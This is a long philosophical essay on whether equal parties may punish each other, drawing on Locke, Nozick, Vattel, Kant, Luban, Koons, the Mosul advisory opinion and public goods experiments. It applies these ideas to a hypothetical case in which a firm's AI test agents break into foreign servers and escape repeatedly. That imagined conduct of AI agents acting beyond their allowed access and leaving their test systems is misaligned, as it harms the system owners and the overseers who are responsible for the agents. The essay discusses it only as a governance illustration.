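Locke disagrees with Pufendorf at the third step. If punishing someone requires authority over him, equality means that nobody may punish. Locke concludes that everybody may, so he must hold that punishment among equals does not depend on authority. In Pomona College's reading, he has two grounds for this: everyone has a right to preserve mankind by deterring crime, and a criminal forfeits rights that would otherwise protect him. If A has forfeited its right to be left alone, Y does not need to rank above A to act.

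Locke says that people cannot voluntarily give away their right to life but can forfeit it by committing a crime, and it is hard to explain the difference. He is also inconsistent about how much a criminal forfeits. In some passages he says that anyone may destroy a murderer as they would a lion or a tiger, but elsewhere he says that the penalty must be proportionate and decided by calm reasoning. Forfeiture also depends on whether a person actually committed the crime, while others can act only on their belief that he did. If Y is wrong about A, then A has forfeited nothing.

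Locke mostly calls for moderate punishment. A penalty may serve only "reparation and restraint". By restraint he means preventing further offences, so the penalty should be severe enough to leave the offender worse off for committing the crime, give him cause to repent and deter others from copying him. Much of this is what Pufendorf would call security. In practice, Locke adds to Pufendorf's list by allowing a punisher to make an example of the offender for the benefit of third parties, and by allowing people other than the victim to punish.

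Locke gives the right to reparation, unlike the right to punish, only to the person who suffered the damage, although anyone who thinks the claim is just may help him collect. A magistrate may therefore pardon a crime when the public good does not require punishment, but he may not cancel what the criminal owes the victim. If Y decided to drop the matter to keep good relations with X, B would still have its claim against A, though it might never collect. Pomona College, in notes for an earlier class, concludes that a victim who insists on reparation probably has no recourse if the state will not enforce it. Vitoria's sovereign could at least license the victim to seize goods.

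On Locke's view, a coalition member that lost nothing may help deter A and help B recover damages, but it may not demand damages for itself.

### The punished foreigner

Locke's main evidence for this strange doctrine is that states already punish foreigners. In section 9 he asks what right a prince has to execute a foreigner for a crime committed in the prince's country. The foreigner never joined that society, so its legislature has no authority over him. Locke writes that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are "men without authority" to an Indian. If they may punish him anyway, they must be using a power that every person has by nature.

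Grotius had used a similar argument for the Dutch East India Company. But Locke himself gives another explanation of such punishments later in the book. In sections 119 to 122 he says that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even a traveller on the highway, must submit to its government and laws while he is there, though this does not make a foreigner a member. If so, a state can punish a visiting thief because he came in and accepted its protection, and we need not suppose that his fellow travellers could have punished him too.

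Locke could answer that some foreigners never agree to a state's laws. A shipwrecked sailor did not choose to land, and a raider who attacks a village has hardly agreed to its laws. States punish such people, and most of us think they may. This is a problem for anyone who bases the right to punish on consent, but a defender of territorial authority could reply that the state needs the power to protect everyone inside its borders, whether or not an intruder agrees. Pufendorf's point about collective powers would support that reply.

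Another problem is that the natural right to punish covers only breaches of natural law, such as murder and theft. A Pomona College source raises the question of how Locke's state gets its right to punish jaywalkers and people who pay their taxes late. The same problem arises with foreigners, because countries fine visitors for parking offences, which don't breach natural law. Locke must either say that these fines are illegitimate or admit that states have some authority over foreigners that individuals never had. If he admits this, he can no longer infer a universal right to punish from the fact that states punish foreigners.

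Even if the argument succeeded, it would give the coalition only limited support. Locke's foreigner commits his crime inside the country that punishes him. A's agents broke into servers in Y, so Y has something like this case, provided that it treats damage on its soil as a crime there. Other coalition members would have to rely on the universal right itself, which the example was supposed to prove. And if A had merely failed to publish a safety report, that would be hard to call a breach of natural law.

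### Judges in their own case

Locke expects readers to object that people who judge their own cases will favour themselves and their friends, and that anger will make them punish others too harshly. He grants nearly all of this in section 13, and says that civil government is the proper remedy. But he replies that the same objection applies to an absolute monarch, who is only a man and judges his own case while commanding a multitude, with nobody allowed to question him. Locke would rather live without a government than under such a monarch, because nobody would then have to submit to another's unjust will.

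He adds that a person who judges badly "is answerable for it to the rest of mankind". This is the only check on the judge in Locke's state of nature, and he later gives a reason to doubt it in section 125, where he says that people are too passionate in their own cases and too careless about other people's. The rest of mankind may be entitled to correct a biased judge, but on Locke's account they will often not bother. If Y punishes A unfairly, distant governments with no money at stake are likely to regret the incident and do nothing.

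Section 13 is therefore a good argument against absolute monarchy but a much weaker defence of self-judging, because self-judging can do harm even if absolute monarchy is worse. The argument applies to any proposal for a single world authority over AI whose decisions nobody could review. Such an authority would also be a judge in its own cause, with far more power than Y.

When critics asked where anyone had ever lived in a state of nature, Locke pointed to the rulers of independent governments, who are all in that state with one another (section 14). Only an agreement to form one political community ends it, so other treaties do not. Promises made in a state of nature are still binding, such as a bargain between a Swiss and an Indian in the woods of America. X and Y could therefore owe each other duties under an AI treaty and still have no common judge.

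Locke argues in section 145 that a political community acts as one body towards the rest of the world, so when an outsider harms a member, the whole community is engaged in seeking reparation. All of Y therefore has a stake in B's loss. Standing laws govern how citizens deal with each other, but Locke thinks they can guide foreign affairs much less, because so much depends on what foreigners do. He leaves these matters to the prudence of whoever holds the power to conduct them. The people of Y thus have rules that protect them from arbitrary treatment by their own government, while A can rely only on that government's good sense.

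Locke held that men who live together by reason without a common superior are in a state of nature, not of war. War begins when someone uses force without right or declares a settled intention to use it. If there is no court to end the war, the innocent side may continue until the aggressor offers peace, repairs the wrong and gives security for the future. On the question of who decides which side is innocent, Locke cites Jephthah, the biblical commander who called on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then led out his army. Locke says each person must decide in his own conscience whether to do the same, and will answer for it on the day of judgment. This procedure is no better than Vitoria's, which required the prince to consult advisers.

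In sections 124 to 126, Locke explains why people leave this condition. It lacks a settled and known law that everyone has accepted as the standard of right and wrong. The law of nature is plain to all rational creatures, he says, but interest and ignorance keep people from applying it to themselves. There is also no impartial judge with authority to apply a settled law, and often no power to enforce even a correct sentence, since offenders who are strong enough will resist and can destroy those who try to punish them. In section 136, Locke sums up these problems by describing each person as "judge, interpreter, and executioner" of an unwritten law in his own case.

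### Nozick on procedures that the accused cannot trust

Locke lets the accused complain of a wrong verdict. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, also lets the accused object to how the punisher reached it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick begins with Locke's state of nature and accepts that everyone in it may punish. He adds that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, a person may do it only if they know that the condition holds. Punishing A would violate its rights unless A is guilty, so Y may not punish A on a guess, even if the guess turns out to be right.

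Nozick concludes that a person may resist anyone who tries to judge him by a procedure that is unreliable or unfair, or whose reliability he has had no chance to assess. This puts a burden on the punisher that Vitoria and Suárez left out. Y would have to show X how it traced the agents to A and ruled out other explanations. A secret intelligence finding might be accurate, but X would not have to accept it on Y's word alone.

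Under this rule, the parties may still disagree about reliability as much as about guilt. X can call any procedure unreliable when it dislikes the result, and Y can call its own excellent. Nozick imagines people in the state of nature hiring protective agencies, one of which becomes dominant in its territory. Every agency has the same right to protect its clients from procedures it considers unreliable, but only the dominant one can consistently enforce its view. Nozick requires it to compensate people whom it disadvantages by stopping them from enforcing their own rights. But the strongest party still decides whose procedures count, and it has its own clients to protect. Between states, this arrangement would let a great power reject every foreign inquiry into its developers while imposing its own on others.

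I think the valuable part of Nozick's argument is the duty to disclose, which does not depend on having a dominant agency. An accuser who publishes his method lets neutral outsiders check it. The accused may still refuse to listen, but it is harder for him to pretend that no case was made against him.

### Barrett and the experiments on punishment

Nozick and Locke both worry mainly about judges who are biased or mistaken. In *Punishment and Disagreement in the State of Nature* (2020), Jacob Barrett argues that decentralised punishment would break down even among people who sincerely want to do right, mainly because they disagree about what is right. He supports this with evidence from public goods games, in which economists test whether people will pay to help a group and to punish those who don't contribute.

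*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, reports one of the best-known versions, run with 240 students in Zurich. Four players each received 20 units of money and chose how much to put into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four, so a player who gave *g* ended with 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*, where *G* was the group's total. Each player ended with 32 if everyone gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything. But each unit a player gave cost him 0.6 on balance, whatever the others did, so a purely selfish player would give nothing.

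In one condition, players could see what the others had given and then pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the target. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round so that no two players met again. A punisher therefore could not profit from the target's better behaviour later, and a purely selfish player would not punish. Yet 84% of players punished at least once, mostly targeting those who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, about 39% of players gave their whole endowment, whereas in the last round without it, about 59% gave nothing.

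These results fit Locke's view better than the view that people are wholly selfish, since many people will pay to enforce a norm without a government. They do not show that Locke's uninvolved bystander will punish, because every punisher had just lost money to the free riders. The players were also equal in a way that states are not, because each could hurt the others at the same price.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported much less encouraging results in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). They ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, keeping groups fixed for ten rounds. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some of this was probably revenge by players who had been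 punished earlier and suspected the generous contributors of doing it.

Most public goods games with punishment do not let punished players retaliate in the same round. Nikos Nikiforakis allowed it in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), and players retaliated against roughly a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. These results, from students playing for small sums of money, fairly closely match Locke's warning that resistance makes punishment dangerous to the punisher.

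*Normative Conflict and Feuds* (2012), by Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening, reports the experiment closest to Barrett's thesis. They compared groups in which everyone benefited equally from the common project with groups in which some members benefited more. The unequal groups had two plausible rules of fairness. Members could all contribute the same amount, or they could contribute different amounts so that everyone earned about the same. Punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud when these rules conflicted. The threat of feuds sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled the groups' gains from cooperating.

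Barrett's explanation is persuasive. Someone who knows he cheated may accept a penalty, but someone who thinks he followed the right rule will see the penalty as a new wrong and punish it in turn. Two honest people can keep this up for a long time, each thinking the other started it. More virtue would not necessarily help, because it might make both more determined.

The evidence is less decisive about whether disagreement matters more than wickedness. The players who punished generous contributors in 2008 may have held a different view of fairness, but spite and revenge explain much of their behaviour at least as well. The experiments also used small anonymous groups that could not appoint an arbitrator, whereas states can negotiate and have reputations to protect. But the players saw exactly what everyone had contributed, while X and Y dispute the facts as well as the rule, which gives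 both sides more room for honest error and for excuses.

### Locke's three missing things in AI safety

All three of Locke's defects are present in a dispute over AI, but the missing law may be the hardest to remedy. Most people would agree that A's agents should not have broken into B's servers, so Y can appeal to a rule that A probably accepts too. Suppose instead that A trains a very capable model behind weaker safeguards than the coalition demands, or publishes one for anyone to download. The coalition may consider this reckless, while A and X sincerely believe that the risk is small and that wide access protects people from a monopoly. Because the parties have not agreed on a law, even an impartial judge would have to choose between their views of acceptable risk. Greater power to enforce the sentence might make matters worse, because X would treat the punishment as an attack and try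 to retaliate. The coalition should therefore try to agree with X, before any accident, on a few narrow rules, such as a ban on test agents reaching outside systems, and on who will examine the logs if an agent does reach one. Where they cannot agree, Pufendorf's limits are safer than Locke's right to punish. Under those limits, the coalition may defend its members, help them recover real losses and ask for security against a danger it can demonstrate, but it should not punish A for breaking a rule that A never accepted.

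## 1749 to 1797: sovereign equality and the common enemy

Pufendorf's limits work best when one party has injured another and the two can still settle. They help less against a state that attacks one neighbour after another and breaks every promise it makes, because its next victim has suffered nothing yet and has no claim. Christian Wolff, Emer de Vattel and Immanuel Kant all held that states are equals. Vattel and Kant concluded that no state has authority to judge another, but they also wanted other states to be able to unite against an incorrigible one, which is hard to do without judging it.

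### Wolff's commonwealth

Wolff, a German philosopher, tried to reason his way to the common superior that nations lacked. In *The Law of Nations Treated According to a Scientific Method* (1749), he treated all nations as citizens of one great commonwealth, the *civitas maxima*. He reasoned that nature had already joined them in a society for their common good, so we may presume that they consent to its laws. Since nations cannot all assemble and vote, Wolff imagined a ruler who lays down whatever they would agree to if they reasoned correctly. For practical guidance, he looked to what the more civilised nations had approved.

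An imaginary ruler cannot hear a case, so if X and Y disagree about what reason requires of a country whose firms test hacking agents, each will claim that the ruler is on its side. Relying on the civilised nations instead gives the decision to whichever countries call themselves civilised, and those countries may well have an interest in the verdict.

Vattel, a Swiss lawyer and diplomat, admired Wolff but rejected his commonwealth of nations. *The Law of Nations, "Preface" and "Preliminaries"* (1758) argues that people form a civil society by giving up some of their rights to a body that can make laws and compel obedience. Nations have never done this, so Vattel had to explain how they could share a law that nobody had authority to apply. Liberty Fund's *Vattel* describes the book as the most important work on the law of nations of the eighteenth century.

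### Each nation as its own judge

Like Locke, Vattel places nations in a state of nature with one another, and he adds that their rights do not depend on their strength. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant," he writes, and a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom, so whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for every other. If Y may disable a data centre in X on the basis of its own investigation, X may do the same to Y. A government that rejects X's right to do this cannot consistently defend Y's.

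He then distinguishes perfect duties, which another nation has a right to enforce, from imperfect ones, which it has only a right to request. A duty is imperfect whenever it depends on the judgment of the nation that owes it. Vattel's example in *Of a Nation Considered in Its Relation to Others*, the second book of the same work, is a country that asks its neighbour to sell it corn. The neighbour may decide whether it can spare any, and the country that asked must accept a refusal. X's duty not to let agents loose in B's servers looks perfect. A duty to share its safety research with Y would probably be imperfect, so Y could complain if X refused but could not freeze X's assets.

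In section 21 of the Preliminaries, Vattel applies this independence to disputes. Each nation claims to have justice on its side, and neither the parties nor other nations may judge between them. The nation in the wrong sins against its own conscience, he says, but because it might be in the right as far as others can tell, they cannot accuse it of breaking the laws of the society of nations. This goes well beyond the old rule against judging one's own cause, since it also disqualifies disinterested nations.

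In sections 50 to 52 of the second book, Vattel still lets a nation resist an attack and even anticipate one, though not on "vague and uncertain suspicions". An injured nation may use force to obtain full reparation. It may also punish the offender severely enough to deter both the offender and potential imitators, and may disable the offender if necessary. Pufendorf would have allowed only reparation and security. Vattel goes further because he derives the right to punish from each nation's right to its own safety, so he does not think the punisher must be a superior.

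It is odd to let Y punish X while saying that nobody may decide whether X did wrong. The most plausible reading is that Y acts on its own opinion but cannot bind anyone else to it. X may resist if it disagrees, and outsiders must treat both as lawful belligerents while the fighting lasts. This system is coherent, and it keeps every other country from being drawn into a quarrel between two as a judge. But if Y is mistaken, X has only its own strength to protect it.

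Because Vattel ties punishment to safety, he also rejects Grotius's claim that a king may punish grave crimes against nature anywhere. A nation that has suffered nothing has no safety to restore. In section 7, Vattel says the claim "opens a door to all the ravages of enthusiasm and fanaticism". He gives the example of Europeans who attacked American nations on the pretext of civilising them and teaching them the true religion.

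Vattel's best example, in section 55, is the Spaniards' trial of the Inca ruler Atahualpa. He says they could have punished Atahualpa if he had violated the law of nations in his dealings with them. Instead they accused him of killing some of his own subjects and having several wives, matters for which he did not answer to Spain, and condemned him under Spanish law. A coalition that punished X for falling short of a safety standard its own members wrote would be doing something similar. X's agents may be far more dangerous to outsiders than anything Atahualpa was accused of, but that would be a reason for the coalition to rely on the danger, which it would have to show, rather than on its standard.

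### The mischievous nation

In section 53 of the second book, Vattel describes a nation "of a restless and mischievous disposition" that is always ready to injure others and stir up trouble inside their borders. He says all the others may form a coalition to repress and chastise it, and to permanently deprive it of the power to hurt them. In the Preliminaries, he likewise allows all nations to use force against one that openly violates the laws of their natural society. Section 70 of the second book extends this to a nation that openly tramples on justice.

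Vattel knew that this seemed to contradict his rule against judging other nations. He answers in section 70 that others should assume a nation has made an honest mistake if there is any room for doubt. A nation that makes one unjust claim injures only the target of that claim, but if its whole conduct shows that it respects nobody's rights, it injures everyone, and everyone may respond.

This is a sensible distinction, and it would protect X after a single escape. A pattern of similar wrongs is harder to explain as an accident, and X would have had several chances to change its behaviour. But a finding about X's character has to rest on findings about particular acts, and section 21 says that nobody may make those for anyone else. If X has a plausible defence to each of ten break-ins, the coalition cannot prove contempt for justice from the number of break-ins alone. It has to reject at least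 some of the defences, which requires judging X's acts.

Vattel's example of a common enemy is Philip II of Spain, whose conduct, he says, was enough to unite all Europe against him. He approves of Henry IV of France's plan to humble Spanish power, though Henry was Spain's chief rival and stood to gain a great deal from it. Vattel may have been right about Philip, but he let an interested party judge who the common enemy was and did not see that this needed explaining.

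The permitted remedy is also very broad, since permanently removing a nation's power to injure others could mean almost anything, including destroying the nation. In AI, the capacity to do harm overlaps heavily with the capacity to do useful work, so a coalition that took away X's ability to run dangerous agents might have to take away most of its computing industry. The coalition's own firms would presumably benefit from the reduced competition.

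### A neighbour that grows too strong

In sections 42 to 50 of the third book, *Of War*, Vattel considers whether states may attack a neighbour that frightens them but has injured no one, before it becomes too strong to resist. He says that its growth alone gives them no right to attack. A ruler who gains provinces by inheritance or free election wrongs nobody, even if the gain alarms his neighbours. They may attack only if he is powerful and also shows some sign that he intends to use his power unjustly.

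Past injustice, greed or a thirst for domination can be that sign. The neighbours may then ask the ruler for guarantees, and if he refuses, they may act first. Vattel allows them to act without certainty when waiting for it would be too dangerous. If a stranger in a forest points a musket at a traveller, the traveller may defend himself before he is sure that the stranger means to fire. Vattel also recommends milder precautions, especially alliances that balance the stronger power.

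On this reasoning, X's lead in AI does not justify force by Y. If X's agents have escaped repeatedly and X has hidden the evidence, Y may ask for inspections or some other assurance, and X's refusal would count against it. Still, X might refuse because inspectors could steal its trade secrets. The musket example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the traveller can see the weapon and where it is pointing, while Y may see only that a data centre uses a lot of electricity.

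Many of Vattel's contemporaries were less careful. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick writes in *The Elements of Politics* that eighteenth-century Europeans seem generally to have thought a state could properly go to war merely to stop a neighbour from growing formidable. He adds that this view never became a recognised rule of international law.

### Kant on punishment and prevention

Kant shared Vattel's premise of equality but drew a stricter conclusion about punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* dates his *Doctrine of Right* (also translated as *Science of Right*) to February 1797. In section 57, Kant rules out any war of punishment between independent states, for Pufendorf's reason that neither is the other's superior. This means that even an injured nation, which Vattel allowed to punish, may not do so.

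Kant applies this more consistently than anyone before him. Vitoria had allowed the victor to charge the loser for the cost of the war, as a judge would. Kant forbids this in section 58, because the victor would have to declare the other side's war unjust, which would make his own war punitive. The peace terms rest on the victor's power and do not establish who was right. Making peace also implies an amnesty. If Y and X made peace after a conflict over A's agents, Y could not later punish A's directors over the matter.

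A state may still use force when it believes that another has injured it, since it has no court to turn to, but it must first seek reparation peacefully. In section 56, Kant treats retaliation without such an attempt as itself an injury, which can give the other side cause for war. If Y seized A's money after the break-in without first asking X for reparation, X would have its own grievance against Y.

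In the same section, Kant gives states a right to act preventively against a neighbour that is arming, and even against one that has merely become formidable by acquiring territory. He says that a stronger neighbour can wrong a weaker one by its condition alone, before it does anything, and that an attack in these circumstances would be justifiable in the state of nature. Unlike Vattel, he does not require any sign of bad intentions here.

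Kant's right of prevention describes what states may do in a condition that he considers wrong in the highest degree and that they have a duty to leave. Any rights they hold or win there are provisional until they join a legal union. The right is therefore better evidence of how bad that condition is than of how states should behave in it. Read alone, it would let any country that fell far enough behind in AI attack the leader, and a government looking for permission to strike would probably ignore the duty.

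Kant also forbids a state at war to use spies, assassins or false news, because such methods destroy the trust that a lasting peace would need. The ban on spies is hard to reconcile with prevention, which requires a government to know what its neighbour is building. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he remarks that other states may feel compelled to attack one that hoards treasure, though the danger is smaller because they cannot easily find out how much it has. Secrecy about AI may instead increase the danger, because if Y cannot tell how capable X's models are, it may assume the worst.

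### The unjust enemy

Having ruled out punishment, Kant asks in section 60 what an "unjust enemy" could be when every state is judge in its own cause. His answer is a state whose public words or deeds reveal a maxim (a rule on which it acts) that would make peace among nations impossible if every state followed it. His example is breaking public treaties. This threatens the freedom of all nations, so all of them may unite to take away the offender's power to do it.

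Kant's coalition may not divide up the offending state's territory, because its people keep their right to form a state, but it may make them adopt a constitution less inclined to war. It can therefore disarm and reform the offender but, if Kant is consistent, cannot punish it. Vattel's coalition may punish as well, though the offender might find it hard to tell punishment from forced disarmament and reform.

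Kant's test has some advantages over Vattel's. It depends on what a state has publicly said or done, so the coalition cannot rely on a guess about hidden motives. It also does not condemn honest accidents such as A's careless test, which expresses no rule that X could have wanted others to follow. X would fail Kant's test if it announced that its developers could enter any foreign network whenever they needed a realistic test, because no network could be safe if every state claimed the same right.

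The case is harder if X only trains more powerful models than the coalition thinks safe. The coalition might describe X's maxim as "build dangerous systems before anyone can control them", which would be disastrous as a universal rule. X might describe the same conduct as "develop useful technology under our own safety laws", which most states already do. The result depends on which description is right, and the two sides disagree about that. Kant's preferred example, breaking a treaty, does not settle the question either if X never signed one.

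The accusers also have to pass the test. If every state attacked any laboratory it privately considered dangerous, the state of nature would continue. A coalition that acts on this maxim comes close to being an unjust enemy itself. It could do better by acting only on public evidence, after giving X a chance to reply, and under rules it would accept if X's allies applied them to its own laboratories.

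Neither writer says who decides whether a state is the common enemy. Agreement among many states is some evidence, but only if they reach it independently. Twenty governments that all rely on one ally's intelligence add very little to that ally's opinion. Kant comes closest to describing a body that could decide in section 61, where he proposes a permanent congress of states, open to every neighbour and able to settle disputes by something like a civil process. He says that the Assembly of the States-General at The Hague had once served Europe in this way, hearing complaints even from the smallest republics. But his congress is voluntary and its members can dissolve it at any time, so it can judge only states that agree to stay, which the common enemy is the least likely to do.

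### Luban's objections to war as punishment

Modern international law no longer accepts punishment as a reason for war, but Shanks-Dumont and Simon (2026) contend in *Five Legal-Rational Myths of Punitive War and the Carceral State* that punitive violence continues under other justifications. Lang (2026) notes that attempts to defend war as punishment have recently revived in both theory and practice.

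Luban (2011), in *War as Punishment*, thinks the law was right to reject it. He provisionally accepts that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, so he does not object to punishment in general. Pomona College's *Luban on war as punishment* (2014) sets out his five objections to inflicting it by war:

1. The judge is the aggrieved party and is therefore biased.
2. Such a judge is more likely to take revenge than to do justice.
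3. Revenge does not keep to the proportion between punishment and offence that justice requires.
4. War punishes the wrong people.
5. War is the wrong method.

The first objection supports the next two. Luban holds that retribution corrects the offender's false claim that the victim counts for less than the offender. To do this, a judge has to assess impartially how serious the wrong was and how much damage it did, then work out how much punishment will restore the truth. An angry victim is poorly placed to do this. Luban does not rely on the equality of states, and he rejects the argument that sovereignty alone protects a state from judgment, so he disagrees with Kant about why Y may not punish X. If bias disqualifies Y, someone less biased might qualify.

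The last two objections are about war in particular. *Who Does War Punish?* (Appel 2013) quotes Luban, who compares war to a flood or a hurricane and says that punitive war is necessarily collective punishment. He prefers to try guilty leaders in court. The paper also quotes the journalist Joshua Keating, who observed that nobody had made any demand of President Assad when American strikes against Syria were proposed in 2013. The lack of a demand is a useful sign that a measure is punishment, because the target can do nothing to make the measure unnecessary.

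Pomona College objects that bias is a problem for all wars, since states that fight in self-defence are usually afraid, and fear distorts judgment too. That is true, but a state under attack has to act before any judge could hear the case, and its right to fight ends when the danger does. Punishment can nearly always wait, and delay harms the punisher much less, so he has a weaker excuse for judging the case himself.

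Only some of Luban's objections apply to milder measures. A fine on A or a ban on its products would harm far fewer innocent people than a war, and both are ordinary penalties. But the objection about biased judges still applies. If A's competitors set the fine, A has the same reason to distrust the amount as it would to distrust their decision to go to war.

### Koons on treaty organisations

*The Justice of Punitive Wars* (Koons 2026), the most detailed recent answer to Luban, argues that an international treaty organisation may have a just cause for war against one of its members to punish it for wronging another state. The war is a means of forcing the offender to accept punitive terms afterwards, such as payments or changes to its constitution, rather than the punishment itself, so a bloodless victory would be ideal. Even with a just cause, the war must also be necessary and proportionate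 and have a reasonable chance of success.

This answers part of the fifth objection. To answer the fourth, Koons argues that a group can be guilty even when no member is. He imagines a country, Freedonia, where three magistrates vote on whether some foreign settlers flew their own flag, whether that is treason, and whether traitors should die. The executive must carry out whatever follows from the majority's answers to these three questions.

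| Magistrate | Did they fly the flag? | Is that treason? | Should traitors die? | Would vote to execute them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Violet | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Green | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each proposition passes by two votes to one, so the settlers die, although all three magistrates would have voted against killing them if that question had been put to a vote. Koons concludes that Freedonia has committed an injustice that we cannot fully assign to any Freedonian. Firm A could go wrong in a similar way if one team approved internet access, another approved hacking tools and a third removed the usage limits, although all three would have rejected the combination.

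The example makes a good case for collective responsibility but a weaker one for collective punishment. Koons says that punishing a whole need not punish its parts, just as punishing a man does not punish his arm. But a citizen, unlike an arm, has rights. Koons's better suggestion is to take only what people enjoy as members of the group, for example by fining the treasury, and to compensate the innocent out of the proceeds. This is easier to do with a company than with a country, because A's shareholders agreed to risk their investment, while X's schoolchildren made no such agreement.

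Koons argues that Luban's objection about bias would rule out too much. If an injured party could never judge proportionately, a state could not punish traitors or the pirates who attack its citizens. He adds that anger need not become vengeance, because a state can have the collective equivalent of a good temper, feeling the injury but still asking whether it was unjust and how much punishment would be proportionate.

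The comparison with traitors is not very convincing. A state normally tries a traitor in a court separate from the officials he betrayed, and he was subject to that court before he committed the crime. The objection also doesn't depend on every victim being vengeful. A strong enough tendency is sufficient, just as courts disqualify a judge who has money at stake without proving that the money changed his mind. Koons concedes that in practice a state would find it extremely difficult to be impartial about an offence against itself.

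He also imagines that one country commits a massacre but poses no further threat, and that a second country will commit another massacre if the first goes unpunished. Punishing the first country could then be necessary for survival without being self-defence. This could happen, so deterrence cannot be dismissed. But needing to punish does not make a country good at deciding how severely to do it, so it has more reason to look for an impartial judge.

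Koons therefore gives the task to a treaty organisation. He says the organisation needs enough resources to fight, enough interest in the offence to be willing to fight, and enough impartiality to punish justly. International courts are impartial but have no armies. Koons thinks any organisation can be impartial about offences between states as long as no single member is dominant enough to effectively decide any case.

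### When one member dominates

Koons's condition correctly excludes an organisation that one great power controls. But a power can control an organisation in ways that do not show in its voting rules. Suppose that Y supplies most of the coalition's advanced chips and nearly all its intelligence about foreign AI projects. Every member has one vote, but the others cannot check Y's evidence and depend on Y too much to risk annoying it, so Y might win every case without threatening anyone.

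A member can also dominate by blocking. Koons gives the United Nations as an example of the kind of organisation he means. Its Security Council can order enforcement only if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes. A permanent member cannot convict another state alone, but it can block any conviction, including its own. The council may be fairly impartial towards the states it punishes but still unfair overall, because equally guilty states escape.

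A coalition can be biased without a dominant member. Ten medium-sized AI powers could satisfy Koons's condition, and all ten might still profit if X's laboratories closed. His requirement that members have enough interest to fight makes such bias more likely. The interest he has in mind, keeping the organisation strong, is fairly harmless, but the states most willing to pay for a war over AI would probably have other reasons too. A better test would be whether members that gain nothing from the verdict could block it, and whether the accused could see and answer the evidence.

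### When the accused never joined

A member has at least agreed to the organisation's rules. Koons notes that David Rodin, another philosopher of war, thinks a just punisher needs some contractual submission from the offender, and that a treaty could provide it. Kant argues in *Science of Right* that the right to punish cannot rest on the wrongdoer's promise, because the wrongdoer would then also have to decide whether he deserved punishment, and so would be his own judge. In his view, a citizen is subject to punishment because he lives under a common law with a tribunal separate from him. For a treaty organisation, this means that the treaty needs both X's signature and a tribunal whose findings X cannot overrule. The treaty should also say whether X can escape a charge by resigning.

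A state that never signed has accepted neither the rules nor the tribunal. This is the most likely case in AI, since the governments most inclined to take risks have the least reason to join. A coalition under the draft AI treaty proposed in 2025 would face it at once. Koons limits his main thesis to members and admits that an organisation might wrong an outsider. His fallback is that any state could in principle punish another justly, and he is sympathetic to Cécile Fabre's view that the right to punish belongs to the victim. On that view, the victim could pass its right to the coalition without asking the non-signatory. But this gives up the advantage of the treaty, and the coalition would then have to show that it is impartial, as any self-appointed judge would.

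Koons proposes adding overlapping levels of organisation, so that there is always some group of peers or higher body to appeal to. Under this proposal, the coalition should take its complaint against X to a body that includes both sides and let states outside the coalition hear it. If no such body exists, or a veto stops it from acting, the extra levels do not help, and the coalition's verdict that X deserves punishment remains the opinion of one side.

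## 1925 to 2025: self-help without force in international law

The first regular world tribunal for disputes between states, the Permanent Court of International Justice, opened at The Hague in 1922, and the International Court of Justice took over its work in 1946. Both could judge only states that had consented, so neither was a common superior for every dispute. But both courts and a few temporary tribunals heard cases in which a state had acted on its own view of its rights, and their rulings now settle much of what Vitoria and Vattel left to a ruler's conscience.

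### Votes in one's own dispute

After the First World War, Britain and Turkey both claimed the province of Mosul, in what is now northern Iraq. The *Lausanne Peace Treaty* of 1923 gave them nine months to agree on a frontier, after which the dispute would go to the Council of the League of Nations, where Britain had a permanent seat. They did not agree, and in September 1925 the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether a Council decision would bind the two sides, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether Britain and Turkey could vote on it. The correspondence printed with the court's *Advisory Opinion No. 12* includes the letter that set out these questions.

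The court replied in November. According to the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012), it held that the Council's decision would be binding and had to be unanimous. Britain and Turkey could debate and vote, but the Council should not count their votes, since that would give each a veto over its own case.

The Council still had to accept this advice. The Turkish representative, Munir Bey, argued that it could do so only by a unanimous vote that included his. The Council overruled him, did not count his vote against, and treated the opinion as unanimously adopted. It thus applied the disputed rule in the vote on whether to accept that rule. About a week later it left Mosul in Iraq, then under British control, and Turkey accepted nearly the same border in a treaty of June 1926.

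The Spectator's *Turning from The Hague Court to the League itself* (1925) reports that Munir Bey also asked who the members of the Council were, and answered that they were only diplomats or politicians, who ought to represent their own countries' interests rather than judge others. The magazine found his speech distressing, but he had a point, because France and Italy, Britain's wartime allies, kept their votes. Excluding the parties to a dispute from the vote removes the most obviously interested judges, but their rivals, partners and fellow offenders can still vote.

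*Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Valentin Jeutner, Völkerrechtsblog, 2019) argues that the court should not have used the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". In Jeutner's view, the rule protects the impartiality of courts and has no place in a political council. If it applied to politics, nobody affected by a measure could vote on it. This objection is good when a council makes general policy, but weaker when it decides a single dispute and binds the loser. Jeutner's other complaint is more serious. He says that Lord Curzon, the British negotiator, had assured Turkey that the Council could decide nothing without Turkey's consent. If so, Turkey never agreed to let the Council bind it against its will, and a fairer way of counting votes would not fix that.

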